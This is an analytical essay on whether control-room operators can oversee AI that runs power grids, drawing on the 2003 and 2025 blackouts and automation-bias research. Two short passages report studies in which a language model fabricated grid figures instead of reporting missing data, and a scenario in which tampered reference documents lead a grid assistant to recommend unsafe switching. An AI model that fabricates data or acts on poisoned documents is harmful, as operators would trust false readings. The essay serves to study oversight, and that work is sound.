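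The comparison exaggerates how much she misses. Most readings barely differ from the previous ones, and she can learn more from a single well-designed alarm than from thousands of unchanged voltages. The important things she misses are patterns across many measurements, none of which crosses a limit. An AI can learn to use those patterns, but alarm software that checks one limit at a time does not detect them.

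Many alarm systems have fallen well short of the guidance. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) put the power industry's average at 2,000 alarms a day, with peaks of 350 in ten minutes. The recommended average was 144 a day. According to the same report, operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute soon abandon the alarm list and look for the problem some other way. In the 2005 study, only about a third of 37 refinery and petrochemical consoles averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation. These figures are old, and companies have had time to improve.

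Sending the operator more raw data would not help. Kelly expects the volume of data to keep growing while the number of operators stays about the same. Marot and colleagues estimate the increase at two to three orders of magnitude, and Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission company, says that real-time operation is already too complex for people to analyse.

### The grid, the AI's estimate and the AI's next action

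Even if our operator could read all 5,000 measurements, she would learn more about the grid without necessarily learning more about the AI. She may be missing any of three things:

- **The state of the system.** The town's second line is out of service.
- **The AI's estimate and forecast.** The AI's network model lists that line as available, so its forecast gives the town a backup supply.
- **The AI's next intended action.** It is about to open breakers and leave the town dependent on the other line. ("Intended" here means only what the software will do if nothing changes and nobody stops it.)

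She already knew the state of that line, and lacked only the AI's estimate and its next action.

More measurements would not have shown her the AI's estimate. Suppose the second line is a reserve that normally carries no power. The screen then shows zero whether the line is ready for use or a crew has taken it apart, so she can't tell from the reading which of these the AI assumes. Two AI systems can also produce different estimates from identical readings, for instance because one replaces a missing value with the last known figure and the other with a forecast. Marot and colleagues note that AI works on learned representations of reality, so a person and a machine may interpret the same situation differently. An estimate can also get worse while every sensor works correctly. CISA and its partners warn that models of an industrial process can drift over time.

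The operator also cannot predict the AI's action from its estimate alone. The operator might know that the AI expects 1,080 megawatts on a line rated for 1,000, but the AI could respond by moving generation, switching lines or disconnecting customers. Its choice depends on how its designers weighed cost against risk. Timing makes prediction harder still. Switching a line is quick, but starting a power station can take hours, so Marot and colleagues want decisions planned over a longer period instead of one snapshot at a time. An AI that does this might start a power station at noon because it forecasts an overload at four, which looks like a waste of fuel to someone who has only the noon measurements.

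RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports a hint of this problem in thousands of simulations of a grid where some operators had AI. As the researchers gave AI to more operators, the performance of the whole grid began to slip. Operators with AI chose from a wider range of options, and those without it struggled to make sense of their unexpected moves. Simulations can't establish how well real people would cope, but these show that a grid can perform worse when some of its operators can't anticipate the others.

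Some systems contain a plan that a person could read. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, an AI that keeps a list of planned actions for each aircraft and the conditions that start and complete them. Its developers built a viewer for these plans for training and validation, but decided against showing that much detail in routine operation because it would burden controllers unnecessarily. That may well be the right choice, but it means the AI's next action can be recorded in readable form without appearing on the controller's screen.

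Other systems, such as neural networks that map current measurements directly to an action, have no plan to show because they compute each action only when the measurements arrive. To predict what such a network will do in ten minutes, engineers would have to run it on forecast measurements, and the prediction would be only as good as the forecast.

Alarm lists are a poor place to report problems the AI has already dealt with. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the British safety regulator HSE, advises that every alarm should have a defined response. If the AI has switched a line and, by its own estimate, solved the problem, the operator has nothing to respond to. A company that followed the advice would keep "congestion relieved" off the alarm list, and the operator would have to find out some other way.

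According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), she needs the assumptions and computation behind a recommendation as well as the recommendation itself. Many companies may be unable to supply these even after the event. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. That is one person's judgement, but it suggests that supplying this information in real time would take more than a new screen.

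### How the alarms failed in 2003

Operators can also lose their view of the grid itself while their computers still receive good data. This happened in Ohio on 14 August 2003, with no machine learning involved, at the start of a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the local power company, stalled while processing an alarm. The rest of the control system generally kept collecting valid measurements, and FirstEnergy could still control its equipment. Its computers also kept sending accurate data to neighbouring organisations, but its own operators received no more alarms, and nothing warned them that the alarms had stopped. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, NERC's analysis, notes that FirstEnergy ran no periodic checks on the alarm software. Its computer support staff therefore had no way to learn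 of the failure for at least 40 minutes.

The operators took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was fine. At 14:32, the neighbouring company AEP phoned to say a line the two companies shared had disconnected and reconnected a few minutes earlier. FirstEnergy had no alarm or log of it, and the operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant.

There were other clues that the alarm software had stalled. At 14:41 the main alarm server failed, and the system moved its programs, including the stalled software, to a backup. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Chart recorders in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid value, and the task force found no indication that any operator noticed. Support staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed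 it, but they didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A tree-trimming crew saw one of the contacts. At 15:42, about an hour and a half after the last valid alarm, an operator told support staff about the alarm problem. The cascade that caused the wider blackout began at about 16:06.

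Modelling by the task force indicated that disconnecting some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the next important line in service. The operators had the means and the authority to do that, but they didn't know there was an emergency.

FirstEnergy's computers were receiving data that its operators needed, but the alarm software did not pass it on. A program that read the measurements directly would probably have registered the lost lines within seconds. This is the best argument for letting an AI bypass the operators' display.

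MISO's software also failed that afternoon, for a different reason. Its state estimator produced a poor solution at about 12:15 because its model still showed an out-of-service line as working. An analyst corrected the error, forgot to switch the estimator's automatic mode back on, and went to lunch. When staff restarted it at about 14:40, it failed again because another line had the wrong status. An operator mistakenly told the engineer that this line was in service, and they lost more time before a phone call established that it was out. The estimator and the analysis that depended on it were effectively unavailable for almost four hours.

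The AI in our example had the same kind of error in its network model. The solution from MISO's estimator did not match the measurements, which at least showed that something was wrong. A learned system may produce a confident answer from a bad model unless its designers have added a similar check.

The alarm failure was only one of the causes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also blamed poor tree trimming and FirstEnergy's weak understanding of its own system. The company didn't simulate further failures after it lost a large power station at 13:31, when its alarms still worked.

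NERC later wrote a standard for failures like this. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), companies need a monitor that tells operators when the alarm software fails, and the monitor must not fail along with it. Companies must also be able to show operators the quality of their data, for example whether a value is out of date, outside its expected range or typed in by hand. Both requirements would have helped FirstEnergy's operators, but they would have done little for the operator in our example, whose alarms worked and whose zero reading for the reserve line was current and correct.

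### When the AI also builds the display

FirstEnergy's neighbours had their own computers, so they could report things by phone that FirstEnergy's screens did not show. A company loses some of the protection of an independent source if it uses the same AI to run the grid and to report the grid's condition to the operator.

Letting AI build the display could spare operators much of the overload. In the ideal control room that Kelly describes, a smart system combines alarms, planned outages and market notices into a short account of what has gone wrong, with a likely cause and perhaps a proposed remedy. But if the account and the AI's decisions depend on the same model of the grid, a fault in that model can corrupt both.

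In our example, the company's defence that the operator could have checked the network diagram works only if the diagram doesn't rely on the AI's network model. If it does, she will see two healthy lines when she checks it and become more confident in the mistake.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 actions, and a separate display fails to reveal such a mistake once in 100 cases. If the two failures are independent, a hidden mistake occurs once in 100,000 actions. If the same wrong record causes both, a hidden mistake can occur once in 1,000 actions, 100 times as often. Buying the display from a different supplier doesn't solve the problem if the display and the AI read the same outdated maintenance record.

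A language model adds another risk, because it can display fabricated information. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested an assistant on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, a computer model fed with operating measurements. In their design, the language model selects which analysis to run, and conventional software displays the resulting numbers. For comparison, they removed these protections and had the model generate the figures itself. Only 107 of its 273 answers had numbers that the data supported. In all 30 runs designed to test missing data, the model produced made-up values instead of reporting that data were missing.

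The model had 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a stronger one would probably fabricate fewer values. Still, the operator could not tell a fabricated voltage from a real one without another source.

Real data can also be misleading. Mylonas and colleagues found that, with the protections on, the assistant sometimes fetched the wrong data, such as a generation forecast when the question was about demand. Such errors, along with wrong dates, hours and counts, occurred in 11 of 310 runs. But the answer labeled each value with its source and time, so a careful reader could catch the mistake.

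An attacker could exploit the same weakness. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) imagine someone tampering with the documents that a grid assistant consults. The assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. An operator under time pressure accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure, and other tools may then reuse the same false information.

### What the operator may know and the AI may not

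An AI that receives every measurement has a complete view only of what the company measures. In 2003, the first of the three FirstEnergy lines failed while carrying just 44% of its rated load. An AI with all the data would have had good reason to consider the line safe, because no sensor recorded the height of the trees below it. The ratings were also optimistic. FirstEnergy had calculated many of them assuming a cooling wind of 6.3 feet per second, but the wind in parts of the Akron area that afternoon was between 0 and 2 feet per second.

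FirstEnergy's operators didn't know about the trees either, but several people who had seen or measured something unusual phoned them. Staff at a nuclear plant called about what looked like nearby line failures, and MISO called about a possible overload. Such calls are routine in running a grid. When a data link fails, operators in neighbouring control rooms read values to each other by phone and enter them by hand. An operator may also have heard that a repair crew needs another hour, or remember that a certain breaker tends to stick in cold weather.

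Companies can give some of this knowledge to the AI. Kelly's project already combined alarms with outage data and operators' logs, and software could transcribe phone calls. So this advantage may shrink, but records often lag behind events. In 2003, some companies updated the status of their equipment on a shared North American system only once a day. An AI that relied on those updates could have been many hours behind a person who had just spoken to the crew.

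Measurements can also be false. Suppose a town uses 100 megawatts and receives 60 over one line and 40 over another. If the second meter drifts to 30, the measured supply is 90, which doesn't match the demand, so software can flag the error. But if an attacker changes that reading to 30 and the demand reading to 90, the figures still match. More measurements make this harder but not impossible, since the attacker has to alter more of them consistently.

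The operator's screen would show the same false figures. She might still learn that they are false from a technician at the substation, whose report wouldn't depend on the altered data. She would then have to decide whether to trust one caller over thousands of consistent readings. FirstEnergy's operator trusted his screen when he faced a simpler version of that choice at 14:32.

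## Whether an operator can notice and intervene in time

Even an operator with a perfect display would need time to use it. She has to detect that something is wrong, understand the problem, decide what to do and do it. Her supervision is useful only if:

*time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window*

The intervention window runs from the first detectable sign of a bad decision until nobody can prevent its effects. An operator has to notice the problem and act within that window, and the time to act includes the time the equipment needs, which can be hours for a power station. The same condition applies to faults that no AI caused, and most of the evidence comes from those.

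Thapa and colleagues want companies to judge AI in critical infrastructure partly by how quickly they can contain a failure after detecting it. This measure is useful, but it excludes the time before detection, which can be the longest part, as it was at FirstEnergy in 2003.

### A slow overload

Suppose the line in our example, which carries 1,080 megawatts against a limit of 1,000, will sag into the trees after 20 minutes. The reading reaches the operator's screen within a minute. She needs three minutes to work out what has happened and four to find a remedy and simulate it. The remedy is to shift 267 megawatts from one power station to another, which takes about seven minutes if the stations can change their output by 40 megawatts a minute. The total is about 15 minutes, which leaves five to spare, so she would be too late if she spent six minutes on the phone first.

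When the AI, operating in closed loop, left the town dependent on one line, the operator had 20 minutes to reverse the switching and probably needed only a few. But her screen showed no sign of a problem, so she would have missed it even with two hours.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Voltage problems can develop much faster than overloads. On an alternating-current grid, some of the power, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. If the voltage rises too far, power stations disconnect to prevent damage. When a station that was absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises further for the stations that remain.

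On 28 April 2025, a cascade of this kind blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first ever caused by overvoltage, according to *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, on the official investigation. The official explanation does not involve AI, but the case shows how little time operators can have to intervene.

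The trouble started half an hour earlier, at 12:03, when power and voltage began to swing across the grid. They swung again at 12:19. Spanish operators followed a protocol shared with France, which included connecting more lines and reducing exports. The swings died down, but the measures left many lines lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped too low during the swings. After 12:22 they began switching reactors back on.

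The last 84 seconds went as follows, according to the briefing and POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise at many points, while large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts disconnecting across several regions |
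| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The system collapses |

The loss of synchronism came 22 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected. Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026), in *The Race between Protection and Control*, model cascades like this one and assume that an operator needs 30 seconds to switch a reactor by hand. On that assumption, an operator who saw the disconnection and instantly chose the right reactor would still have been eight seconds late. The model's fast automatic devices respond in 20 to 150 milliseconds. Albustami and colleagues also cite the final report's conclusion that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

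Counting from 12:32:00 helps only a little, because the operator would still have had just 57 seconds before the Granada disconnection. If switching takes 30 seconds, she would have had 27 left to notice the voltage rise, understand it and choose a reactor. One reactor might not have been enough. The voltage was still below 420 kilovolts at 12:32, within Spain's upper limit of 435, so she would have had to act on the upward trend before the voltage exceeded any limit.

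At 12:32 on the day of the 2025 Iberian blackout, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service. The rest was available, but ENTSO-E found that operators could not connect it soon enough because manual switching takes time. They also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were providing, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026).

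In the overvoltage that brought down the Spanish and Portuguese grids on 28 April 2025, the voltage was more than 10% above its nominal value for only 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026). European rules for classifying grid incidents count high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, so this overvoltage did not count as one.

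### When did the window open?

All of this assumes that the first detectable sign came in the last minute or two, which is debatable. After the second round of swings, the control room decided to bring in another power station, a gas plant in Andalusia, to help control the voltage. The plant needed an hour and a half to start, according to the Spanish grid company Red Eléctrica's own report, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), and the blackout came before it was ready. If the company had ordered the plant to start at 10:30, it could have been ready at noon.

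Accounts differ on whether there was any warning at 10:30 of what followed. Red Eléctrica maintains that no sign before noon could have predicted it. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by a US research institute, treats the morning's large and rapid voltage fluctuations as a symptom of ineffective voltage control and a precursor to instability. Neither source is neutral, because Red Eléctrica was running the grid, and Iberdrola and Endesa, energy companies that run power stations in Spain, paid for EPRI's review. But ENTSO-E's briefing also dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30.

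If those variations count as the first detectable sign, people had about two hours, long enough to do something useful. The sign is much easier to recognise with hindsight, though. It is also uncertain whether that one plant would have been enough, although POWER reports that the investigators' simulations showed larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

Acting in time is necessary for useful intervention but not sufficient, because the action can make another problem worse. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) finds that connecting 11 lines helped calm the swings but worsened the overvoltage. The operators were following established procedure, and *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, concludes that grid companies should check such procedures for side effects as the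 grid changes.

### Four operators to check one AI

Spanish operators carried out more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. EPRI points out that the tools operators use to follow the state of a grid typically run every 5 or 10 minutes, so people who switch quickly can act again before the tools show the effects of their earlier actions. An AI could do this far more easily.

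Suppose an AI in advisory operation proposes one action every 15 seconds, or 240 an hour. If a proper review takes one minute, reviewing them all would occupy four operators full time. In practice the company would need a fifth, because four would have no slack, and every review that ran over a minute would add to a backlog they might never clear. The reviews also affect each other, because while one operator checks whether a breaker can open safely, her colleague may approve an action that changes the answer.

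A company is unlikely to hire five people to check software that it bought partly to save work. If one operator has to approve every action instead, she has 15 seconds for each, which is enough to read the recommendation but rarely enough to check it against the network diagram. She could also spend half her time reviewing a sample. She could then review 30 of the 240 actions each hour, so a dangerous action would have a seven-in-eight chance of going through unreviewed.

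The more sensible option is to send her only the actions that matter. If those are 5% of the total, she gets 12 an hour and needs 12 minutes to review them. But then something has to decide which actions matter. The AI in our example would have classed its switching as routine, because its network model showed the town had a second line. A separate rule, such as "ask before leaving any town on one line", would have failed in the same way if it used the same outdated record.

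Dangerous actions are even harder to notice when they are rare, because people are bad at finding things they seldom encounter. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, an operator who reviews 720 in a twelve-hour shift will see no dangerous actions on about half her shifts. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for particular objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reviewing switching proposals is a different task, but there is little reason to expect that people would do better when only one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous.

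### Watching a machine that is usually right

Automation bias takes two forms. A person may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or follow the machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment with 80 students on a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that they knew to be reliable, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

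Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), 25 airline pilots flew a simulator and missed about half of the automation failures. Almost all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning that no other instrument supported. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there, which is a concern for accident investigations that rely on interviews.

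The older experiment most similar to control room work tested experienced air traffic controllers. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman gave them a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the tool was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower workload. When it missed a conflict, they were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the tool. An average over normal days could therefore show that the tool improves safety, even though it makes controllers worse at detecting the conflicts it misses.

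People who only watch a process also understand it less well. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave students a navigation task with varying levels of help from an expert system, then made the system fail. Students who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions afterwards than those who had worked by hand. They knew the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what the facts meant. Keeping people involved in the decisions reduced this loss of understanding. The task was simple and the participants had no professional experience, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a control room, but the mechanism plausibly does. An operator can read every value on her screen and still need several minutes to work out why the grid is in that condition.

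Takeover times also vary a lot between people. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) timed 26 drivers in a simulator as they resumed control from an automated car when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest would have needed more than the 22 seconds between the Granada disconnection and the loss of synchronism just to resume control of a machine they already knew how to drive. If a company plans around the average takeover time, some of its operators will be too late.

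### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review mentioned earlier in discussing the phrase "in the loop", combines 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone.

The average combines very different results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by about half a standard deviation. People apparently struggled to tell which of the AI's answers to overrule. This is a problem for approval steps, because a company is most likely to install an AI where it outperforms the operators.

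The results from Vaccaro and colleagues don't settle whether control room operators can oversee AI effectively. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight: taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, and performing better together than either could alone. Vaccaro and colleagues mainly tested the third, which is the most demanding, but a control room may need only the first two. Most of the experiments also scored average performance, whereas a blackout does vastly more damage than an inefficient switching action. An operator who wrongly rejects ten good proposals with little consequence and stops one disaster could lower the average but still prevent much more harm than she causes.

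More recent work comes closer to control-room conditions but still relies heavily on students. Amazu and colleagues had 92 people, with an average age of 25, respond to alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and some were staff who knew the process. The researchers split them into four groups of 23. The first worked without extra help, the second had software that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had all this plus AI decision support. In the hardest task, participants faced a flood of alarms and had to keep a reactor from overheating during the 18 minutes before a colleague in the plant could fix the cooling.

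The faults were in the plant's equipment, so the experiment is better suited to measuring whether AI helps people in an emergency than whether they would catch the AI's mistakes. Its most useful idea for oversight is to look for warning signs in data that a control room already records, such as how long an operator takes to switch a faulty control to manual, how many procedures she opens and how she handles alarms. Amazu and colleagues found that some of these measures helped predict whether a participant would respond correctly. A company might use them to notice that an operator has lost track of the process before she has to take over. It would have to be careful about using the same data to discipline operators, because they would soon learn to open procedures just to improve their records.

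### Losing the skill to take over

Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay rather than an experiment. Designers automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator mostly to monitor the system, a task people do poorly, and to take over when the automation fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, but the operator has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

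Suppose an operator works 180 shifts a year and relieves one overloaded line per shift. If an AI takes over 99% of those cases, she gets fewer than two a year. Those are the cases the AI couldn't handle, perhaps because a sensor had failed or the grid was in a state that its training data didn't cover. With so little practice, she may have forgotten how to relieve even an easy overload by the time she has to deal with one of these.

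An operator who takes over from an AI in an emergency lacks recent knowledge of the grid. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

It also matters which skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' manual control of the aircraft had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Control-room work is nearly all mental, so an operator who remembers how to open a breaker may still forget how to tell which one to open.

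Skill can fade quickly, according to a study of doctors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind 28.4% of the time in the three months before it was introduced, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Grid operators may be at greater risk of losing skill, because the doctors kept doing the same job every day, while an operator may go months without an emergency.

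The usual remedy is practice in a simulator. According to EPRI, Europe has no collective requirement for simulator-based training or for standard training and certification of grid operators. North American standards require emergency training with simulation, at least for companies whose equipment could destabilise the wider grid. Training for an AI failure should include cases where the AI keeps running and appears confident while its data are wrong. If the simulated AI always signals that it has failed, operators will practise taking over without having to notice the problem themselves.

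An operator can safely forget how to do a task if the company has a reliable automatic fallback for it and never expects a person to do it. Losing the skill becomes dangerous when the company's emergency plan still names her as the fallback but her daily work gives her no practice.

### Is human override an illusion?

A sceptic could easily conclude from this evidence that a human override does little more than protect the company's reputation, because people miss rare errors, trust machines too much, take too long to understand what is happening and forget how to take over. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an "illusion of human control".

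The sceptics are right about the last 22 seconds before the blackout in Spain. No display or training course would have let a person switch enough reactors by hand, and a stop button would have been useless. The same is true of any closed-loop AI whose mistakes do damage within seconds. In such cases, the company needs automatic protection and shouldn't count the operator as a safeguard.

The argument does not hold in general, because many control-room decisions leave much more time. The same Spanish control room had responded to the swings within minutes, and ENTSO-E judged that its measures had worked. The operators may deserve only part of the credit, since Red Eléctrica traced the first swing to a solar plant and reported that the swing stopped once the plant stabilised. In 2003, MISO's analyst also caught the first error in the state estimator's model.

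Some control-room tasks leave ample time to correct an error, as an incident at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, shows. In February 2021, an operator saw the cursor move on his screen and the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, jump from 100 parts per million to 11,100. He immediately changed it back. Officials said that the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach customers and that other sensors would probably have caught the change. They first blamed a hacker, but a former city manager said in 2023 that the employee had probably changed the setting himself by mistake. That would make his response less impressive, but he would have had the same amount of time to correct the error.

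That error was easy to correct because its effects were slow, the change was visible, and the operator could reverse it. Reversibility matters because an operator who can easily undo her own intervention can act on a suspicion. If the only remedy is to disconnect a city, she will want to be sure first, and that may take up the time she has left to act. In 2003, FirstEnergy's remedy was to cut off thousands of customers, which few operators would do on the basis of a phone call.

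Someone new to the situation can also notice what the operators on duty have missed. At Three Mile Island, the night crew spent more than two hours interpreting each new reading to fit their first explanation. Then a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift suspected the stuck valve, and the crew closed a backup valve behind it. The core was already overheating by then, so a second opinion would have been much more valuable an hour earlier.

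People are also most useful when they know something the AI doesn't, which fits the finding that human-AI combinations do well when the person is better at the task. The operator in our example was probably worse than the AI at choosing switching actions in general, but she was better at this one because she knew about the maintenance crew.

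## Displays, explanations and independent checks for operators

The operator in our example knew that a crew had taken the town's second line out of service, but the AI assumed the line was available and was about to switch. A good display would have shown her that assumption while she could still intervene. Designers can attempt this in several ways, but most of these methods rely on the same grid model as the AI and can repeat its mistakes.

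### Several options instead of one recommendation

If an operator receives only one recommendation and rejects it, she usually has to find another remedy herself, possibly in a hurry, so accepting it takes much less effort. TenneT's GridOptions instead shows Dutch operators a range of strategies, with evidence for and against each. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call this approach "evaluative AI".

For our overloaded line, the screen might compare two remedies. Opening some breakers costs almost nothing but leaves a town on a single line, while shifting 267 megawatts between power stations is expensive but keeps every town's backup. An operator can weigh that trade-off more easily than she can judge a lone instruction to open the breakers. But our AI wrongly listed the town's second line as available, so the screen would have made the dangerous remedy look cheaper and just as safe.

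GridOptions plans up to 24 hours ahead. The operator first looks at what will happen if nobody changes anything, to see which equipment will be overloaded and when. She then adds the AI's strategies to the table, compares them, and opens a drawing of the substation to see the exact switching. She makes every decision and carries it out herself.

A strategy based on a forecast can go out of date. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis based partly on observation in TenneT's control room, reports that when forecasts don't match real conditions, operators have to search for remedies across scattered tools. Koster's redesign of GridOptions therefore shows uncertainty over time.

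### What the GridOptions study measured

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it, one at a time, in the control room. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks and filled in a questionnaire about trust. Three of them then returned for larger tasks, which they carried out freely while the researchers recorded them. These three also rated the tool's usability and their own workload. The researchers chose two of them for doing very well in the first round and the third for doing less well.

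| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99 | 3 |

Four operators completed every task without help. Two asked a question about the substation drawings, two needed help more often, and nobody failed. Task success here means that operators could find their way around the tool, but it is weak evidence of the quality of their decisions. The trust score comes from a group that had little experience of AI and was neutral about relying on it but positive about its potential. The workload score is the lowest possible, but it comes from three people in a calm session, and Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the result might differ in a stressful situation.

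The test included no cases of poor AI advice, as the paper acknowledges, so it does not show that operators would notice such advice. An operator who accepted every suggestion without thinking could also finish quickly, report little effort and like the tool.

Operators sometimes skipped the last step, which was to open the substation drawing, because they already knew which switching actions the strategy involved. That is sensible for experienced staff, but it may matter more than the scores because the drawing is also a place where an operator might notice that a strategy relies on the wrong equipment. A follow-up study could plant an outdated maintenance record in a few of the cases and count how many operators notice. It would help if outsiders ran that study, since two of the five researchers are affiliated with TenneT.

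### Showing what the AI will do next

In closed-loop operation, the operator needs to see an action before it happens and know how long she has to change it. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If a line will overload at 16:00 and the remedy is to start a power station, which takes three hours, the last time to decide is 13:00. An operator who blocks the AI's plan at 12:30 has half an hour to change her mind before she needs a faster remedy.

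In our example, a message such as "Two breakers will open in 60 seconds. The town will then depend on Line A, with Line B in reserve" would probably have prevented the blackout. It shows the AI's assumption that Line B is available to someone who knows it is out of service, though it does not correct the AI's model. The message delays the action by a minute, which is acceptable when the line has 20 minutes before it sags into the trees, but would have been disastrous in the last minute before the Spanish blackout.

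Choosing how far ahead to show the AI's plans is hard, because a short preview leaves no time to object and a long one fills the screen with plans that the AI will probably revise. Veyrié and Kebir (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, held workshops with expert controllers to find acceptable preview times and decide which explanations were worth showing. Their interface displays the state of the automation, its proposed actions and who is in charge of each task, with brief reasons.

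### Warnings when the AI is unsure

An AI could also request help before a problem occurs. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, tested this idea in a competition with 100 participants. The participants' programs ran a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks while an opponent program disconnected a line about once a day. A participant's program could alert an imaginary operator when its confidence in its own actions was low.

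Each alert used one point of the operator's "attention budget", which held at most three points and refilled at 1.5 points a day. An alert counted only if it came between ten minutes and an hour before a blackout, because a later alert would leave a person no time to study the problem and an earlier one would be too unspecific to help.

The two best programs each got through 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. The winner sent about 0.63 alerts a day, or roughly 80 over the 132 simulated days it kept the grid running, so most of its alerts did not precede a blackout. Some of those alerts may have marked real dangers that the program then avoided. But no person played the operator, and the attention budget is only a guess at how many alerts a real operator would tolerate.

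Another result suggests that warnings become harder to design as the AI improves. Marot and colleagues attached simple alarm rules to two example programs. The rules warned successfully in 14 of 24 scenarios with a program that never acted, but in only 10 with one that actively solved problems. Better rules, which simulated the loss of further lines, raised the figures to 21 and 13. A passive program fails for obvious reasons, such as an overload while another line is out of service. A capable program handles those cases, and its remaining failures are harder to predict.

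A low-confidence warning also cannot reveal a mistake that the AI makes confidently. In our example, the record of Line B was wrong but complete and consistent, so nothing would have triggered an alert.

### Letting the operator ask "what if?"

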